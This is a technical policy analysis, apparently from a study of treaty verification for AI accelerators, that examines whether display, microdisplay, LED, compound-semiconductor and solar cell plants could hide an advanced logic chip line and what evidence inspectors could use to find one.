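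Premise 1, that the building can house the production line, is therefore true for a large display plant. The weak points are the lithography bay's floor and, for an EUV line, the space below it.

### Why display tools cannot make processors

The building is suitable for chip production, but the machines in it are not. Display tools take rectangular sheets of a fixed size, so their robots and chambers cannot hold a 300-millimetre wafer without a special carrier. An engineer could probably make one, but the optics are a much bigger problem.

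The finest line a lithography machine can print is roughly

R = k × λ / NA

λ is the wavelength of the light. NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens collects, and k depends on the process and cannot go below 0.25 for a single exposure. ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:1965Ci*, an immersion DUV scanner, has a wavelength of 193 nanometres and an NA of 1.35. With k at 0.27, that gives about 38 nanometres, which is the resolution ASML lists. Nikon's best display machine prints 1-micrometre lines with 365-nanometre light. Solving for NA, with k between 0.27 and 0.5, gives a value of only about 0.1 to 0.18.

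Nikon has good reason to keep the display machine's aperture small, because sharper optics would leave much of the glass out of focus. The image stays sharp over a depth of about λ / NA², or 10 to 40 micrometres for the display machine and only about a tenth of a micrometre for the immersion scanner. A sheet of glass several square metres in size is never flat to a tenth of a micrometre.

The small aperture also allows a large image, which makes it possible to expose large areas quickly. Nikon's Generation 8 machine exposes a 2.2 by 2.5 metre plate in 47 seconds. At that rate it covers the area of almost 6,000 wafers an hour, about 20 times as much as ASML's fastest immersion scanners.

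Display machines align exposures too poorly for the repeated-exposure method that let SMIC make 7-nanometre-class chips without EUV. The best overlay, or alignment accuracy, of any Nikon display machine is ±230 nanometres, against 2.5 nanometres for the NXT:1965Ci and 0.9 for a newer model, ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:2100i*. Transistor gates in a 7-nanometre processor are less than 60 nanometres apart, so a contact that missed by 230 nanometres would land about four gates away. Display machines also project the mask at its actual size, whereas a chip scanner shrinks the image to a quarter of the mask's size. Any flaw in a display mask therefore reaches the glass at full size.

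A display plant could try to make a processor from the large transistors it already builds on glass. If each transistor and its connections took up a square ten micrometres on a side, the 80 billion transistors of an H100 would cover eight square metres, more than a whole Generation 8 sheet. The H100 fits them on about eight square centimetres of silicon. The transistors on glass would also be slow, because electrons move far less easily through their thin films than through a silicon crystal.

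So the hidden line would need its own version of nearly every tool, starting with the scanners. Hiding it in a display plant still depends on premise 4, that the tools arrive unnoticed.

### Display plants that handle silicon wafers

The display factories discussed so far work on glass, but makers of microdisplays for headsets use silicon wafers. A headset magnifies a screen a few centimetres from the eye, so the pixels must be only a few micrometres across, and transistors on glass are too big to fit under them. Microdisplay makers therefore put the pixel circuits in the wafer, which they call a backplane, and build the display on top.

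To make OLED-on-silicon screens (OLEDoS, or micro-OLED), the display plant receives a wafer with finished circuits, patterns metal electrodes on it, deposits organic layers by evaporation, seals them and cuts the wafer into screens about an inch across. All OLEDoS screens now on sale use white light and colour filters, according to *삼성D, 차세대 마이크로 디스플레이 'RGB 올레도스' 투자 추진* (김, 2026). Samsung Display wants to deposit red, green and blue materials directly, which wastes less light but requires masks aligned to within a micrometre. Liquid-crystal-on-silicon (LCOS) is an older design used in projectors and some smart glasses. A layer of liquid crystal sits between the wafer and a glass cover, and each pixel reflects light from a lamp.

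Sony has long led the market for OLED-on-silicon, and I-Connect007 lists SeeYA, BOE, SIDTEK and OLiGHTEK among its Chinese competitors. Pandaily's *SeeYA Technology Clears IPO Review* (2025) gives SeeYA 35.2 percent of the market for headset and smart-glasses displays, second to Sony. Rayvision has a 200-millimetre line in Qinzhou, in southern China (LEDinside, 2026). SeeYA's plant in Hefei uses 300-millimetre wafers, the size that advanced logic uses. Samsung Display plans a 300-millimetre line costing about 300 billion won, according to Wang's *Samsung Display reportedly taps Sunic for KRW300 billion RGB OLEDoS push* (2026). Mass production there should start in 2028.

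SeeYA is the hardest case for sorting factories by their official products. In the company's listing document, *首次公开发行股票并在科创板上市之上市保荐书* (2025), the underwriter 国泰海通 lists SeeYA's products under two headings of China's industrial classification, display-device manufacturing and wearable-device manufacturing. The plant can start up to 27,000 wafers a month, according to the Chinese electronics newspaper 中国电子报 (2024). A hidden line making 100,000 accelerators a year would start between 280 and 1,400 wafers a month, or 1 to 5 percent of the plant's capacity. A treaty that exempted factories by industry code would exempt this one, and its ordinary wafer traffic could easily hide the extra boxes of wafers.

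The plant also seems to have had plenty of spare capacity. SeeYA's revenue in 2024 was about 280 million yuan. If it had started 27,000 wafers every month, that would come to about 860 yuan per wafer, roughly the price of a blank one, so it must have been using only a small part of its capacity. An innocent explanation is that the headset market has grown slowly and the company expects large orders from one customer. But an inspector would also expect a wafer plant used as a cover to have much idle space and modest sales.

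The plant lacks equipment for making transistors because other companies supply the silicon backplanes. OLED-Info's *Viewtrix to IPO in Hong Kong* reports that the Chinese designer Viewtrix has 40.7 percent of the market for these backplanes. Viewtrix owns no fab and relies on outside foundries, according to its draft prospectus, published by the Hong Kong stock exchange (HKEX). SeeYA will buy the backplanes for its big customer from a related company, iRay Technology, which is better known for X-ray detectors. SeeYA expects those purchases to make up 26.5 to 33 percent of its buying in 2026.

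The backplanes are not advanced chips. A pixel several micrometres wide has enough room for transistors from much older process nodes, so the foundries do not need 7-nanometre tools.

A microdisplay plant needs 300-millimetre wafers, wafer boxes and a wafer lithography machine, so finding them doesn't show an inspector that the plant is making something else. Better evidence would be an immersion or EUV scanner, an ion implanter (which shoots atoms into silicon to make it conduct), or furnaces that run far hotter than organic materials can withstand. Wafer deliveries are also useful evidence, because a microdisplay plant buys wafers with circuits already on them, while a logic line starts from blank ones. Engineers use some blanks to test their tools, but hundreds every month that never come out as displays would not be normal.

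Cost is another check. Samsung Display's 300 billion won investment is around 200 million dollars, roughly the price of one EUV scanner. A complete logic line inside such a plant would cost far more than the investment in its declared product, and a listed company would have to hide the difference from its auditors.

This category is growing. *Goertek's 12-inch AR wafer fab could double waveguide output* (Li, 2026) reports that Goertek, a Chinese electronics manufacturer, has begun mass-producing optical parts for smart glasses on 300-millimetre wafers. If smart glasses sell well, more factories will handle the same size of wafer as TSMC without making processors.

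### Panel-level packaging

Some display makers have also started to do advanced packaging on their glass lines. Manufacturers usually form the fine wiring that links dies and memory on round, wafer-sized carriers, but large packages leave much of a circle unused. A 300-millimetre wafer has room for only four packages measuring 100 by 100 millimetres, while a rectangular panel of 510 by 515 millimetres has room for 25. Display makers are well placed to do this panel-level packaging because they have decades of experience moving and coating rectangular sheets of glass.

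Display lithography can also print much of the wiring in advanced chip packages. Nikon's *DSP-100*, a machine for panel-level packaging, prints 1-micrometre lines with an overlay of ±0.3 micrometres, about the same as the company's Generation 6 display machines, and uses their multiple-lens design. The densest links between a processor and its memory are finer than this, and some packages use small pieces of silicon for them.

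Innolux, a Taiwanese panel maker, has spent years developing the method on its smaller, older lines, TrendForce reports. Taiwan's panel makers are closing LCD lines of Generation 5.5 and below, and either selling the buildings or keeping the lines for packaging, according to Kuo (2026) in *Panel makers turn old fabs into AI-advanced packaging hubs*. Powertech, a packaging company, paid the panel maker AUO nearly NT$6.9 billion for a plant to use for packaging, according to Kuo and Chen in *Display makers exit old LCD plants as chipmakers hunt cleanrooms*.

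None of this involves making transistors in the plant. The dies arrive finished, and the plant's lithography is as coarse as before. The presence of AI processors in a display plant would therefore not be a violation, provided the plant had declared its packaging work.

A hidden logic line's dies must be packaged with memory, and a plant that already packages processors for legitimate customers could also help a violator by doing this work. The volumes are small for such a plant. At 25 packages to a panel, 100,000 accelerators fill 4,000 panels, and a DSP-100 that exposes 50 panels an hour would need about 80 hours for each layer of wiring, which the plant could fit into a few weekends.

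A display plant that packages accelerators would have to account for the dies it uses. Every legitimate die comes from a fab that inspectors already watch, and every accelerator contains a known number of dies. If the plant ships more accelerators than its die deliveries can explain, the extra dies came from an undeclared fab.

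## LED, III-V and wide-bandgap power device plants

A compound semiconductor is a crystal of two or more elements, such as gallium and nitrogen, that does a job silicon does badly or not at all. Some compounds emit light, some amplify very fast radio signals, and some switch large currents in chargers and electric cars. The factories that use them share some chemistry but differ a lot as possible cover for advanced chip production. LED plants mostly work on sapphire, radio-chip and laser plants on gallium arsenide or indium phosphide, and power-device plants on silicon carbide (SiC) or on gallium nitride (GaN) grown on silicon. LED, radio-chip, laser and SiC plants differ greatly from an advanced logic line, but makers of GaN on silicon increasingly work in the same buildings as makers of silicon chips.

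### LED plants

An LED plant starts with a disc of sapphire, usually 100 or 150 millimetres across, and grows the semiconductor on top. Workers load dozens of these wafers into shallow pockets in a graphite carrier, which spins inside a reactor at about 1,000 degrees Celsius while gases flow over it. One gas carries gallium and another is ammonia:

Ga(CH3)3 + NH3 → GaN + 3CH4

In metal-organic chemical vapour deposition (MOCVD), the GaN forms as a crystal on the sapphire, and the methane leaves with the exhaust. By changing the gases, the operator grows a few micrometres of GaN, then light-emitting layers a few nanometres thick that also contain indium, then a top layer containing some magnesium.

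The rest of the process is short. The plant etches through the top layers to reach the GaN underneath, adds a transparent conductor, metal contacts and an insulating coat, grinds the sapphire much thinner and breaks it into chips. Four to six masks are enough. Many LED plants print them with an aligner, a machine that holds a full-size mask just above the wafer and shines light through it without a lens. The finest line is roughly

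R ≈ 1.5 × √(λ × g)

where λ is the wavelength and g is the gap between mask and wafer. With 365-nanometre light and a gap of 10 micrometres, that gives about 2.9 micrometres, some 75 times coarser than a single exposure on an immersion scanner.

The cleanroom can also be much dirtier. An LED chip might cover half a square millimetre, so a speck of dust ruins one chip out of many thousands. In the random-defect model, 90 percent of such chips still work at about 21 fatal defects per square centimetre, more than 200 times the density at which half of large processors work. Typical LED rooms are ISO 6 or 7, with somewhat cleaner air around the lithography.

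Some LED plants have enough floor area. The biggest makers run hundreds of MOCVD reactors. If each reactor takes 30 square metres, including its gas cabinets and a share of the aisle (a guess), a hundred of them cover 3,000 square metres. A minimal advanced logic line needs roughly 2,000 to 6,000. But LED production does not require a low-vibration floor, a tall bay or a full level of pumps below the cleanroom, so premise 1, that the building can hold the line, would fail in a typical LED plant unless the owner rebuilt much of it. The wafer-handling equipment would also have to be replaced, because a 100-millimetre wafer has room for only about four chips the size of an H100.

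### Radio-chip and laser plants

Gallium arsenide and indium phosphide, like GaN, are III-V materials, named after the old column numbers of their elements in the periodic table. Phones use gallium arsenide amplifiers to transmit, and the lasers that feed optical fibres are mostly indium phosphide. The plants grow the active layers by MOCVD or by molecular beam epitaxy, which deposits beams of atoms on the wafer in a very high vacuum. Gallium arsenide wafers are usually 150 millimetres across and indium phosphide wafers often 100 or less, partly because both materials break easily. After 10 to 20 masks, the plant grinds the wafer to about a tenth of a millimetre thick and often plates metal through it so that heat and current can leave through the back.

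The contacts in these radio chips traditionally contain gold, which damages silicon transistors even in tiny amounts. This makes a working radio-chip plant a poor place for a logic line.

Laser plants print finer patterns than LED plants. Many communication lasers have a built-in grating that selects one colour of light, with a period equal to the wavelength divided by twice the refractive index. For a wavelength of 1,310 nanometres and an index of 3.2, the period is about 205 nanometres and each line about 100. An electron-beam machine can draw such lines, and finer ones, so it looks at first like a way around the lithography problem. Its weakness is speed. The writing time is

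t = dose × area / beam current

Suppose a pattern covers 30 percent of a 300-millimetre wafer, or 212 square centimetres, and the coating needs 100 microcoulombs per square centimetre. A strong single beam, carrying 100 nanoamperes, would take about 59 hours to write one layer on one wafer. Writing 20 layers on each of 280 wafers a month would occupy about 450 machines. This speed is acceptable for a laser maker because the gratings cover a small part of a small wafer.

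### Silicon carbide plants

SiC and GaN are wide-bandgap materials, which means it takes more energy to free an electron in them than in silicon. They therefore withstand stronger electric fields before they break down, which matters in a switch that must block high voltage. The thickness of the layer that blocks the voltage must be about twice the voltage divided by the breakdown field. For 1,200 volts and SiC's breakdown field of roughly 2.5 million volts per centimetre, the layer must be a little under 10 micrometres thick. Silicon breaks down at about a tenth of that field, so it would need a layer about ten times as thick, with far more resistance.

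SiC plants use much higher temperatures than any chip fab. The crystal grows from vapour at more than 2,000°C, often in a separate factory. The device plant then grows the blocking layer at about 1,600°C and uses an ion implanter to add aluminium, nitrogen or phosphorus. These atoms hardly move in SiC, so the plant has to heat the wafer to between 1,600 and 1,800°C before they settle into useful positions. Silicon melts at 1,414°C, so a logic line has no use for a furnace built for this step, and finding one is good evidence that the SiC production is real.

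The other tools in an SiC plant, including implanters, etchers, oxide furnaces and lithography machines, are much like those in an older silicon fab. The process uses about ten masks, with features of around 0.5 to 1 micrometre. An SiC plant resembles a chip fab more closely than an LED plant does. *GaN Power Devices and Converter Architectures for AI Data Centers* (2026) lists SiC wafers on sale in 150 and 200-millimetre sizes, and Bindra describes a plant that the German chipmaker Infineon opened at Kulim, Malaysia, as the world's largest 200-millimetre SiC power fab.

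In November 2026, Infineon (2026) announced working SiC power devices on 300-millimetre wafers, made with existing silicon equipment at its factory in Villach, Austria. Until then, an inspector could have treated a 300-millimetre wafer as out of place in any SiC plant. Infineon did not list the tools, but the high-temperature anneal must have needed a special furnace. Evertiq's *Infineon processes first 300 mm SiC wafers into working power devices* (2026) reports that the company has no date for volume production and is continuing with 200-millimetre SiC. A 300-millimetre wafer in an ordinary SiC plant would therefore still deserve an explanation for some years.

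### Gallium nitride on silicon

Wafers made entirely of GaN are hard to produce in large sizes, and the 2026 review of GaN power devices gives their usual size as two to four inches (50 to 100 millimetres). Silicon wafers are cheap and large, so makers of GaN power devices grow GaN on them instead.

GaN shrinks about three parts per million more than silicon for each degree it cools. After growth at 1,000 degrees, a GaN film that was free to shrink would end up nearly a millimetre narrower than the 300-millimetre wafer beneath it. Because the film is attached to the wafer, it bends the wafer or cracks. Before growing the GaN, engineers add intermediate layers containing aluminium, which compress the GaN while it is hot and offset the tension that develops as it cools. The problem gets worse with diameter, which is one reason the industry spent years on 150-millimetre wafers.

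The reactor tops the GaN with a thin layer that also contains aluminium. Electrons collect where the two layers meet and flow there with little resistance, and a gate above them switches the flow on and off. The wafer then goes through perhaps 15 to 25 masks of etching, insulation and metal, all of which a silicon fab can do. According to the review, gold-free metal contacts also suit silicon fabs better and reduce the need for separate equipment. A fab that shares tools between GaN and silicon still has to keep gallium away from its silicon wafers.

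The table gives typical figures for the four kinds of plant, with a 7-nanometre logic line for comparison. Individual plants vary.

| Plant | Wafer | Diameter (mm) | Masks | Finest features (micrometres) | Room air (ISO class) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LED | Sapphire | 100–150 | 4–6 | 2–5 | 6–7 |
| Radio and laser | Gallium arsenide, indium phosphide | 50–150 | 10–20 | 0.1–2 | 5–6 |
| SiC power | Silicon carbide | 150–200 | about 10 | 0.5–1 | 5–6 |
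| GaN on silicon | Silicon | 150–300 | 15–25 | 0.2–0.5 | 5–6 |
| 7 nm logic | Silicon | 300 | 80 or more | about 0.02 | 5–6, with minienvironments |

GaN-on-silicon production overlaps with logic production in wafer material, wafer diameter and air cleanliness, but the two still differ widely in feature size and number of masks.

### Silicon fabs that now make gallium nitride

Infineon (2024) announced that it was the first company to make power GaN on 300-millimetre wafers, the largest size, and that it did so in an existing high-volume fab. According to Evertiq, the pilot line at Villach is part of the site's 300-millimetre silicon production and can use the silicon equipment because GaN and silicon processing are so similar. In October 2026 the company said it would invest about €1.1 billion in its existing Villach cleanrooms by 2034, according to Compound Semiconductor's *Infineon to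 establish Europe's first volume 300mm GaN facility*. GaN production there should start by the end of 2027.

Other companies are putting GaN into older 200-millimetre silicon fabs. Texas Instruments converted one at Aizu, Japan, to GaN (Clarke, *TI converts Japanese 200mm fab to GaN, quadruples capacity*) and says it has also piloted the process on 300-millimetre wafers (Texas Instruments, 2024). GlobalFoundries has a 200-millimetre GaN line in Burlington, Vermont, and made its first shipment to Navitas, an American designer of power chips, in September 2026 (Semiconductor Today, *Navitas ships first US-made Gen 5 GaNFast products from GlobalFoundries*). Polar Semiconductor, a Minnesota foundry that has long made silicon power devices, has licensed GaN processes from Renesas and the Belgian research institute imec, and the editor of the trade magazine Compound Semiconductor presents it as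 one of several converts from the silicon industry (*Polar*).

TSMC, by contrast, told Navitas that it would stop making GaN wafers for customers by the end of July 2027, Semiconductor Today reports. LaPedus, in *5 Reasons Why TSMC Is Exiting the GaN Market*, quotes the company as blaming "market dynamics" and suggests that Chinese price competition and the small size of the business contributed to the decision.

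Accounts differ on where TSMC made its GaN devices. An analyst quoted by LaPedus says it used 6-inch (150-millimetre) lines, while Semiconductor Today links the work to Fab 5 in Hsinchu, which TrendForce (2025) lists as an 8-inch (200-millimetre) fab. Either way, TSMC kept GaN out of the 300-millimetre fabs where it makes processors, even though it had both technologies for years. Cost and the age of its equipment explain this at least as well as any technical obstacle.

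TSMC's exit is also spreading its GaN process to other companies. TrendForce (2026) lists Rohm, GlobalFoundries and Vanguard International Semiconductor as licensees. Vanguard, a Taiwanese foundry, will test the process on a mature 8-inch line and plans to start production in the first half of 2028, according to Semiconductor Today's *VIS licenses TSMC's 650V and 80V GaN technology* (2026).

In China, Innoscience makes GaN devices on 200-millimetre wafers and calls itself the largest company that both designs and manufactures them. LaPedus also lists AMSfab, Sanan IC and Runxin Micro among the Chinese foundries expanding in GaN. Sanan IC belongs to Sanan Optoelectronics, one of the world's biggest makers of LED chips, so one group makes both LEDs and power devices.

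Sharing equipment has not made GaN production easy. Samsung's GaN foundry has reportedly failed high-temperature reliability tests, and mass production may slip into 2027 (Hsiao, 2026, *Samsung's GaN rumored setbacks threaten foundry launch*).

Intel has gone furthest in combining GaN and silicon, though only in research. In 2019 its engineers described transistors of both materials on the same 300-millimetre wafer. The circuits are for power and radio, and their silicon transistors do not form a processor. But if a company sold such circuits, its plant would have a good reason to make silicon transistors alongside GaN ones.

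### Whether the label still describes a building

The term "compound-semiconductor plant" still describes a kind of building when the product is LEDs on sapphire or lasers on indium phosphide, because the wafers are small, the rooms are modest and the tools are the wrong size for logic. It still mostly describes the building for SiC, because of the furnaces. For GaN on silicon, it describes only the product. The Villach plant, for example, is a 300-millimetre silicon fab with MOCVD reactors added.

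Most companies will probably keep making GaN alongside silicon, because few could fill a 300-millimetre plant with GaN alone. LaPedus cites a forecast by the market researcher Yole that power GaN sales will reach about $2 billion a year by 2029. If a 200-millimetre wafer carries $4,000 worth of chips, a rough assumption, the world would need about 500,000 such wafers a year, equivalent to some 18,000 300-millimetre wafers a month. One large fab could make all of them. An inspector should therefore be more curious about a new 300-millimetre plant whose operator claims to make only GaN and has no large customers.

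A treaty that exempted compound-semiconductor plants as a class would therefore exempt some working silicon fabs. As hosts, these fabs meet premise 1 better than any display or LED plant because they already have 300-millimetre wafer handling, implanters and hot furnaces, which would reveal a hidden logic line in a microdisplay plant. They do much worse on premise 5, that no inspector has a right and a reason to enter, because their owners are well-known chipmakers whose fabs any sensible list of chip plants would include. A new company that presents itself as a GaN maker, with 300-millimetre tools and no history in silicon, would be a harder case.

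### What an inspector could see on the floor

Wafer size is the quickest check. The pockets in MOCVD carriers are cut to fit the wafers, so an inspector can tell the wafer diameter from a carrier on a bench, even when the reactor is closed. Rows of 100-millimetre pockets are consistent with LEDs or radio chips, and a few 200-millimetre pockets suggest GaN on silicon. Small wafers usually travel in open plastic cassettes, and 300-millimetre wafers in sealed boxes. A sealed box for 300-millimetre wafers in a sapphire LED plant has almost no innocent explanation, except perhaps trials of tiny LEDs for displays, which some companies grow on silicon.

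The wafer material can often be identified by eye too. Sapphire is clear and SiC is usually transparent or lightly tinted, while silicon is opaque and looks like a dark mirror. A plant that claims to make only SiC devices might use a few opaque wafers for tests, but a steady flow of them would be odd.

GaN on silicon is harder to check by eye, but its starting wafer differs from the one used for logic chips. GaN crystals have a six-sided pattern, so makers normally grow them on silicon cut along the (111) plane, where the atoms form triangles. Logic lines use silicon cut along the (100) plane, where the pattern is square. Suppliers mark the orientation on the box, and a broken wafer also shows it, because (100) silicon tends to snap along lines at right angles and (111) silicon along lines at 60 degrees. A plant that makes only GaN should therefore buy almost no (100) wafers. This test does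 not work at a mixed site like Villach, because ordinary silicon power chips also start on (100) wafers.

At mixed sites an inspector could instead estimate GaN output by counting reactors. A chamber that holds five 200-millimetre wafers and completes four runs a day produces about 600 wafers a month, so ten chambers produce about 6,000. If 20,000 wafers a month pass through the plant's lithography machines for the first time, about 14,000 of them are not GaN, unless the plant buys wafers with the GaN already grown. The owner should be able to match those 14,000 to sales of silicon products. This check would expose a large diversion but would probably miss a line of 280 wafers a month, because a 5 percent error in the estimate for ten chambers is 300 wafers.

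Lithography is a better test at that scale. The finest features on GaN and SiC power devices are a few tenths of a micrometre, which older machines can print without immersion optics. An immersion scanner in a plant that makes only power devices would far exceed what the declared product requires, even if it processed few wafers.

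## Solar wafer and cell plants

Crystalline silicon has about 98 percent of the solar panel market, according to ITRPV (2026), the roadmap that solar manufacturers and their suppliers publish each year with the German engineering association VDMA. Solar cell plants therefore have silicon wafers and high-temperature furnaces, which most display and LED plants lack. But a solar cell is a far simpler device than a chip, and its makers tolerate rough wafers, dusty air and ordinary floors.

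### From polysilicon to panel

Production starts at a chemical plant, which turns crude silicon into a gas, distils it and deposits the purified silicon on hot rods. The product is called polysilicon because it consists of many small crystals. An ingot plant melts the polysilicon in a crucible, dips in a seed crystal and slowly pulls the seed upward, so that the molten silicon freezes onto it as a single large crystal. Workers trim this ingot to a square cross-section, and diamond-coated wires slice it into wafers. The wires turn a 49-micrometre layer of silicon into dust for every wafer, ITRPV reports. A cell plant then turns the wafers into cells, and a module plant connects the cells and seals them behind glass.

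Solar polysilicon, wafers, cells and modules are often made in separate factories. Polysilicon plants consist mainly of distillation columns and reactors, and module assembly is light industrial work. Only the wafer and cell plants resemble a chip fab at all.

### How a cell plant works

Most new cells use a design called TOPCon, short for tunnel oxide passivated contact. Kaizuka (2026) estimates that factories could make 988 gigawatts (GW) of these cells a year at the end of 2025, measured by the power they produce in full sun. The cell is one large diode. Light frees electrons in the silicon, an electric field separates them from the positive charges they leave behind, and metal lines collect the current. *Tunnel Oxide Passivated Contact (TOPCon) Solar Cells* describes the usual production sequence:

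1. **Texturing.** A bath of potassium hydroxide removes the saw damage and etches the surface into tiny pyramids, which trap light.
2. **Diffusion.** In a hot furnace, boron from a gas soaks into the front of the wafer. Another bath removes the glass that forms there, and the plant polishes the back.
3. **Rear contact.** The plant grows an oxide film one or two nanometres thick on the back and covers it with about 110 nanometres of polysilicon containing phosphorus. Electrons can tunnel through the film, while most positive charges cannot.
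4. **Passivation.** Aluminium oxide and silicon nitride coatings tie up loose bonds at the surface, where the cell would otherwise lose electrons.
5. **Contacts.** A printer pushes silver paste through a fine screen in lines about 20 micrometres wide, and a furnace bonds the paste to the silicon.
6. **Laser treatment and testing.** A laser improves the front contacts, and the plant sorts the cells by performance.

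Heterojunction cells, the main alternative, have thin layers of amorphous silicon on both sides in place of the boron diffusion. Kaizuka puts their capacity at 100 to 150 GW.

Neither design needs lithography, because almost every layer covers the whole wafer. The metal lines need a pattern, but screen printing is accurate enough for them. Where a cell needs extra boron under the lines or less polysilicon between them, a laser can pattern those areas directly.

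Lithography would also be too slow and expensive. A wafer 210 millimetres square with an efficiency of 25 percent produces about 11 watts. At ITRPV's average price of 9 cents a watt, the finished panel sells for about one dollar per wafer, and that dollar must also cover the silicon, silver and glass. A screen printer processes about 9,000 wafers an hour, while ASML's fastest immersion scanners process 295. A cell maker would need about 30 scanners to match one printer.

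ITRPV lists similar speeds for other solar tools, at about 15,000 wafers an hour for texturing and 15,500 for the tools that deposit aluminium oxide one atomic layer at a time. Boron diffusion is the slowest of these steps, at about 6,000. A plant making 10 GW a year would process about 100,000 wafers an hour and need at least 17 boron furnaces running continuously.

Some of this equipment resembles the equipment on a logic chip line. The tunnel oxide is about as thin as the insulating film in a transistor gate, and furnaces that would look odd in a microdisplay plant are ordinary in a solar plant. Furnaces and deposition tools in a solar plant are therefore weak evidence of advanced chip production. A wafer scanner of any kind would be much stronger evidence.

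### Square wafers and round ones

Solar wafers are the wrong shape for chip tools, but the largest common format, G12, must be cut from a crystal about as wide as a 300-millimetre chip wafer. G12 wafers are squares with 210-millimetre sides, according to pv Europe, so their diagonal is about 297 millimetres.

Solar wafers resemble chip wafers only up to the sawing step. They are around 130 micrometres thick, compared with 775 for a 300-millimetre chip wafer. ITRPV reports that their thickness varies by about 11.5 micrometres across a single wafer. An immersion scanner's image stays sharp over a depth of only about a tenth of a micrometre, so much of the wafer would be out of focus even before texturing covered it with pyramids. Makers of chip wafers grind, etch and polish each slice until it is nearly flat, which solar manufacturers have no reason to do.

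The table sets a TOPCon cell plant beside an advanced logic line. Some of the entries are typical values, and individual plants vary.

| | TOPCon cell plant | 7 nm logic line |
|---|---|---|
| Wafer | Square, usually 182 or 210 mm | Round, 300 mm |
| Wafer thickness (micrometres) | about 130 | 775 |
| Thickness variation (micrometres) | about 11.5 | 1 or less |
| Finest lines (micrometres) | about 20 | about 0.02 |
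| Lithography masks | none | 80 or more |
| Room air (ISO class) | 6–8 | 5–6, with minienvironments |

### What the "nines" measure

People often say that solar silicon is too impure for chips. The industry expresses purity in nines, so that 9N means 99.9999999 percent. A cubic centimetre of silicon has about 5 × 10^22 atoms, so the number of foreign atoms in it is

n = 5 × 10^22 × 10^(−x)

where x is the number of nines. That gives 5 × 10^13 foreign atoms at 9N and 5 × 10^11 at 11N.

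Published purity grades for polysilicon differ. ICIS, which reports commodity prices, gives 6N to 8N for solar polysilicon, with 9N for some premium cells, and 9N to 11N for the electronic grade. RatedPower's *What is polysilicon and how is it made?* gives 7N to 8N for multicrystalline solar cells, 9N to 10N for single-crystal cells, and 10N to 11N for electronics. ITRPV found only single-crystal wafers on the market in 2025, so the higher solar grade is the relevant one. Electronic silicon is then about one nine purer than solar silicon, which means it has about a tenth of the impurities.

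These figures also count only dopants, the elements such as boron and phosphorus that change how silicon conducts, as Bernreuter Research's *A silicon purity of 12N only exists in the world of marketers* explains. They leave out carbon, oxygen and metals, although metals do the most harm to transistors. Some producers advertise 12N, but Bernreuter Research cites measurements from the German company Wacker, the largest maker of polysilicon for chips, in which dopants make up at least nine atoms per trillion, or about 11N.

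Manufacturers then add dopants. PV Tech's *Silicon for solar applications* estimates that this lowers the purity of even 12N feedstock to about 6N in the finished wafer. Chip wafers are also doped, so purity grades such as 12N describe the raw material better than the wafer.

The purity of a cell plant's silicon has little bearing on whether the plant could hide a logic line, because the operator would not make chips from the plant's solar wafers. It would bring in polished 300-millimetre wafers from a specialist supplier, as chipmakers do.

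### Air, floors and services

Solar plants have some cleanrooms, but their particle limits are fairly loose. Cleanroom Technology's *A look at solar manufacturing cleanrooms in the US* lists ISO 6 to ISO 8 for panel and component plants. *Why build ISO 7 cleanrooms for PV generation one after another?*, in the same magazine, favours ISO 7, but it was written by a cleanroom supplier, which has an interest in recommending such rooms. Areas for sawing and module assembly may have no particle limit.

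A speck of dust on a solar cell usually shades or weakens a small spot and leaves the rest working. The random-defect model therefore does not apply, even though a 210-millimetre cell has more than 50 times the area of an H100 die and should be more exposed to dust.

Solar cell plants also have looser limits on floor vibration. Under the Newport criteria, lines 20 micrometres wide need nothing stricter than VC-A, which permits eight times the floor vibration velocity of VC-D. China's 2011 design code for silicon cell factories, *硅太阳能电池工厂设计规范*, has no section on micro-vibration in its chapter on buildings and structure. A 2022 edition has since replaced that code. The 2019 code for thin-film solar factories, *薄膜太阳能电池工厂设计标准*, includes one. Thin-film plants coat large sheets of glass, so they resemble display plants more than silicon cell plants, but they have only about 2 percent of the market.

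A cell plant may run its pipes and cables through a lightly built space overhead instead of having a pump level like a fab's. A safety standard for cell factories in the Chinese province of Zhejiang, *晶硅太阳能电池生产企业安全生产管理规范* (2025), describes such spaces, whose floors can be thin sandwich panels. It forbids two people from standing on the same panel and calls for walkways that can carry about 250 kilograms per square metre. These floors could not support vacuum pumps, so an operator would have to put the pumps beside the line or dig a new level.

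The case for solar plants as cover therefore rests on the building shell. A large cell plant has ample floor area for a minimal logic line and may already have a big grid connection and deliveries of silane and acids. The operator would still have to build the cleanroom, its fans and chemical filters, the pump level and a stable lithography bay, so the hall would save little more work than a warehouse would. Premise 1, that the building can hold the line, is true only if the operator is willing to rebuild most of it.

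### Many plants, and many of them idle

Solar plants are a problem for inspectors more because of their number than because they suit hidden chip production. ITRPV estimates that at the end of 2025 the world could make more than 1,230 GW of wafers, 1,260 GW of cells and 1,460 GW of modules a year, but manufacturers shipped only 706 GW of modules. If cell output was close to module shipments, about 44 percent of cell capacity was idle.

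If the average cell plant can make 5 to 10 GW a year, which is a guess, the world has roughly 125 to 250 of them, with idle capacity equal to 55 to 110 plants. Even a treaty body that could easily watch the world's few advanced fabs would struggle to visit every cell plant regularly.

Most of this capacity is in China. Kaizuka puts the country's share of production at 80 percent, with India next at 5 percent. Axis Intelligence's *China Solar Statistics 2026* (2026), a compilation of industry figures, reports that China made 620 GW of modules in 2025 and had capacity for 1,100 GW, so about 44 percent of its module capacity was also idle.

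Closures have hardly reduced the surplus. ITRPV's estimate of world module capacity fell only from 1,500 GW to 1,460 GW during 2025, a difference small enough to be rounding. Listed Chinese solar companies together lost more than 10 billion yuan in the first half of 2026 (Touriño Jacobo 2026, *Top Chinese PV players’ combined deficit tops RMB10 billion in H1 2026*). In August, eight polysilicon producers pledged to act together on prices (Willis 2026, *Tongwei, GCL Tech, Daqo among eight polysilicon leaders to sign fair pricing pact*). In September, the government turned to new standards on energy use and cost accounting. Caixin Global's *China Moves to Rein In Solar Price War as Oversupply Batters Industry* (2026) describes them as a way to curb sales below cost and speed up consolidation.

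An inspector can't treat a solar plant as suspicious just because it is idle, since many companies have innocent reasons for idling one. A plant that ships few cells but uses a lot of electricity would stand out. The new Chinese rules may lead officials to compare energy use with output. An inspector would want the same comparison, but the records would belong to the state under inspection.

Silver purchases are another check on whether a plant really makes cells. ITRPV assumes that TOPCon cells contain 10.5 milligrams of silver per watt, so a plant making 10 GW a year would need about 105 tonnes. At the June 2026 price of $2,452 a kilogram, that much silver would cost more than $250 million. An operator faking production would have to buy the silver or explain why it hadn't. This check would expose a plant whose declared output was largely invented, but it can't find a small logic line in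 a plant that makes all the cells it declares.

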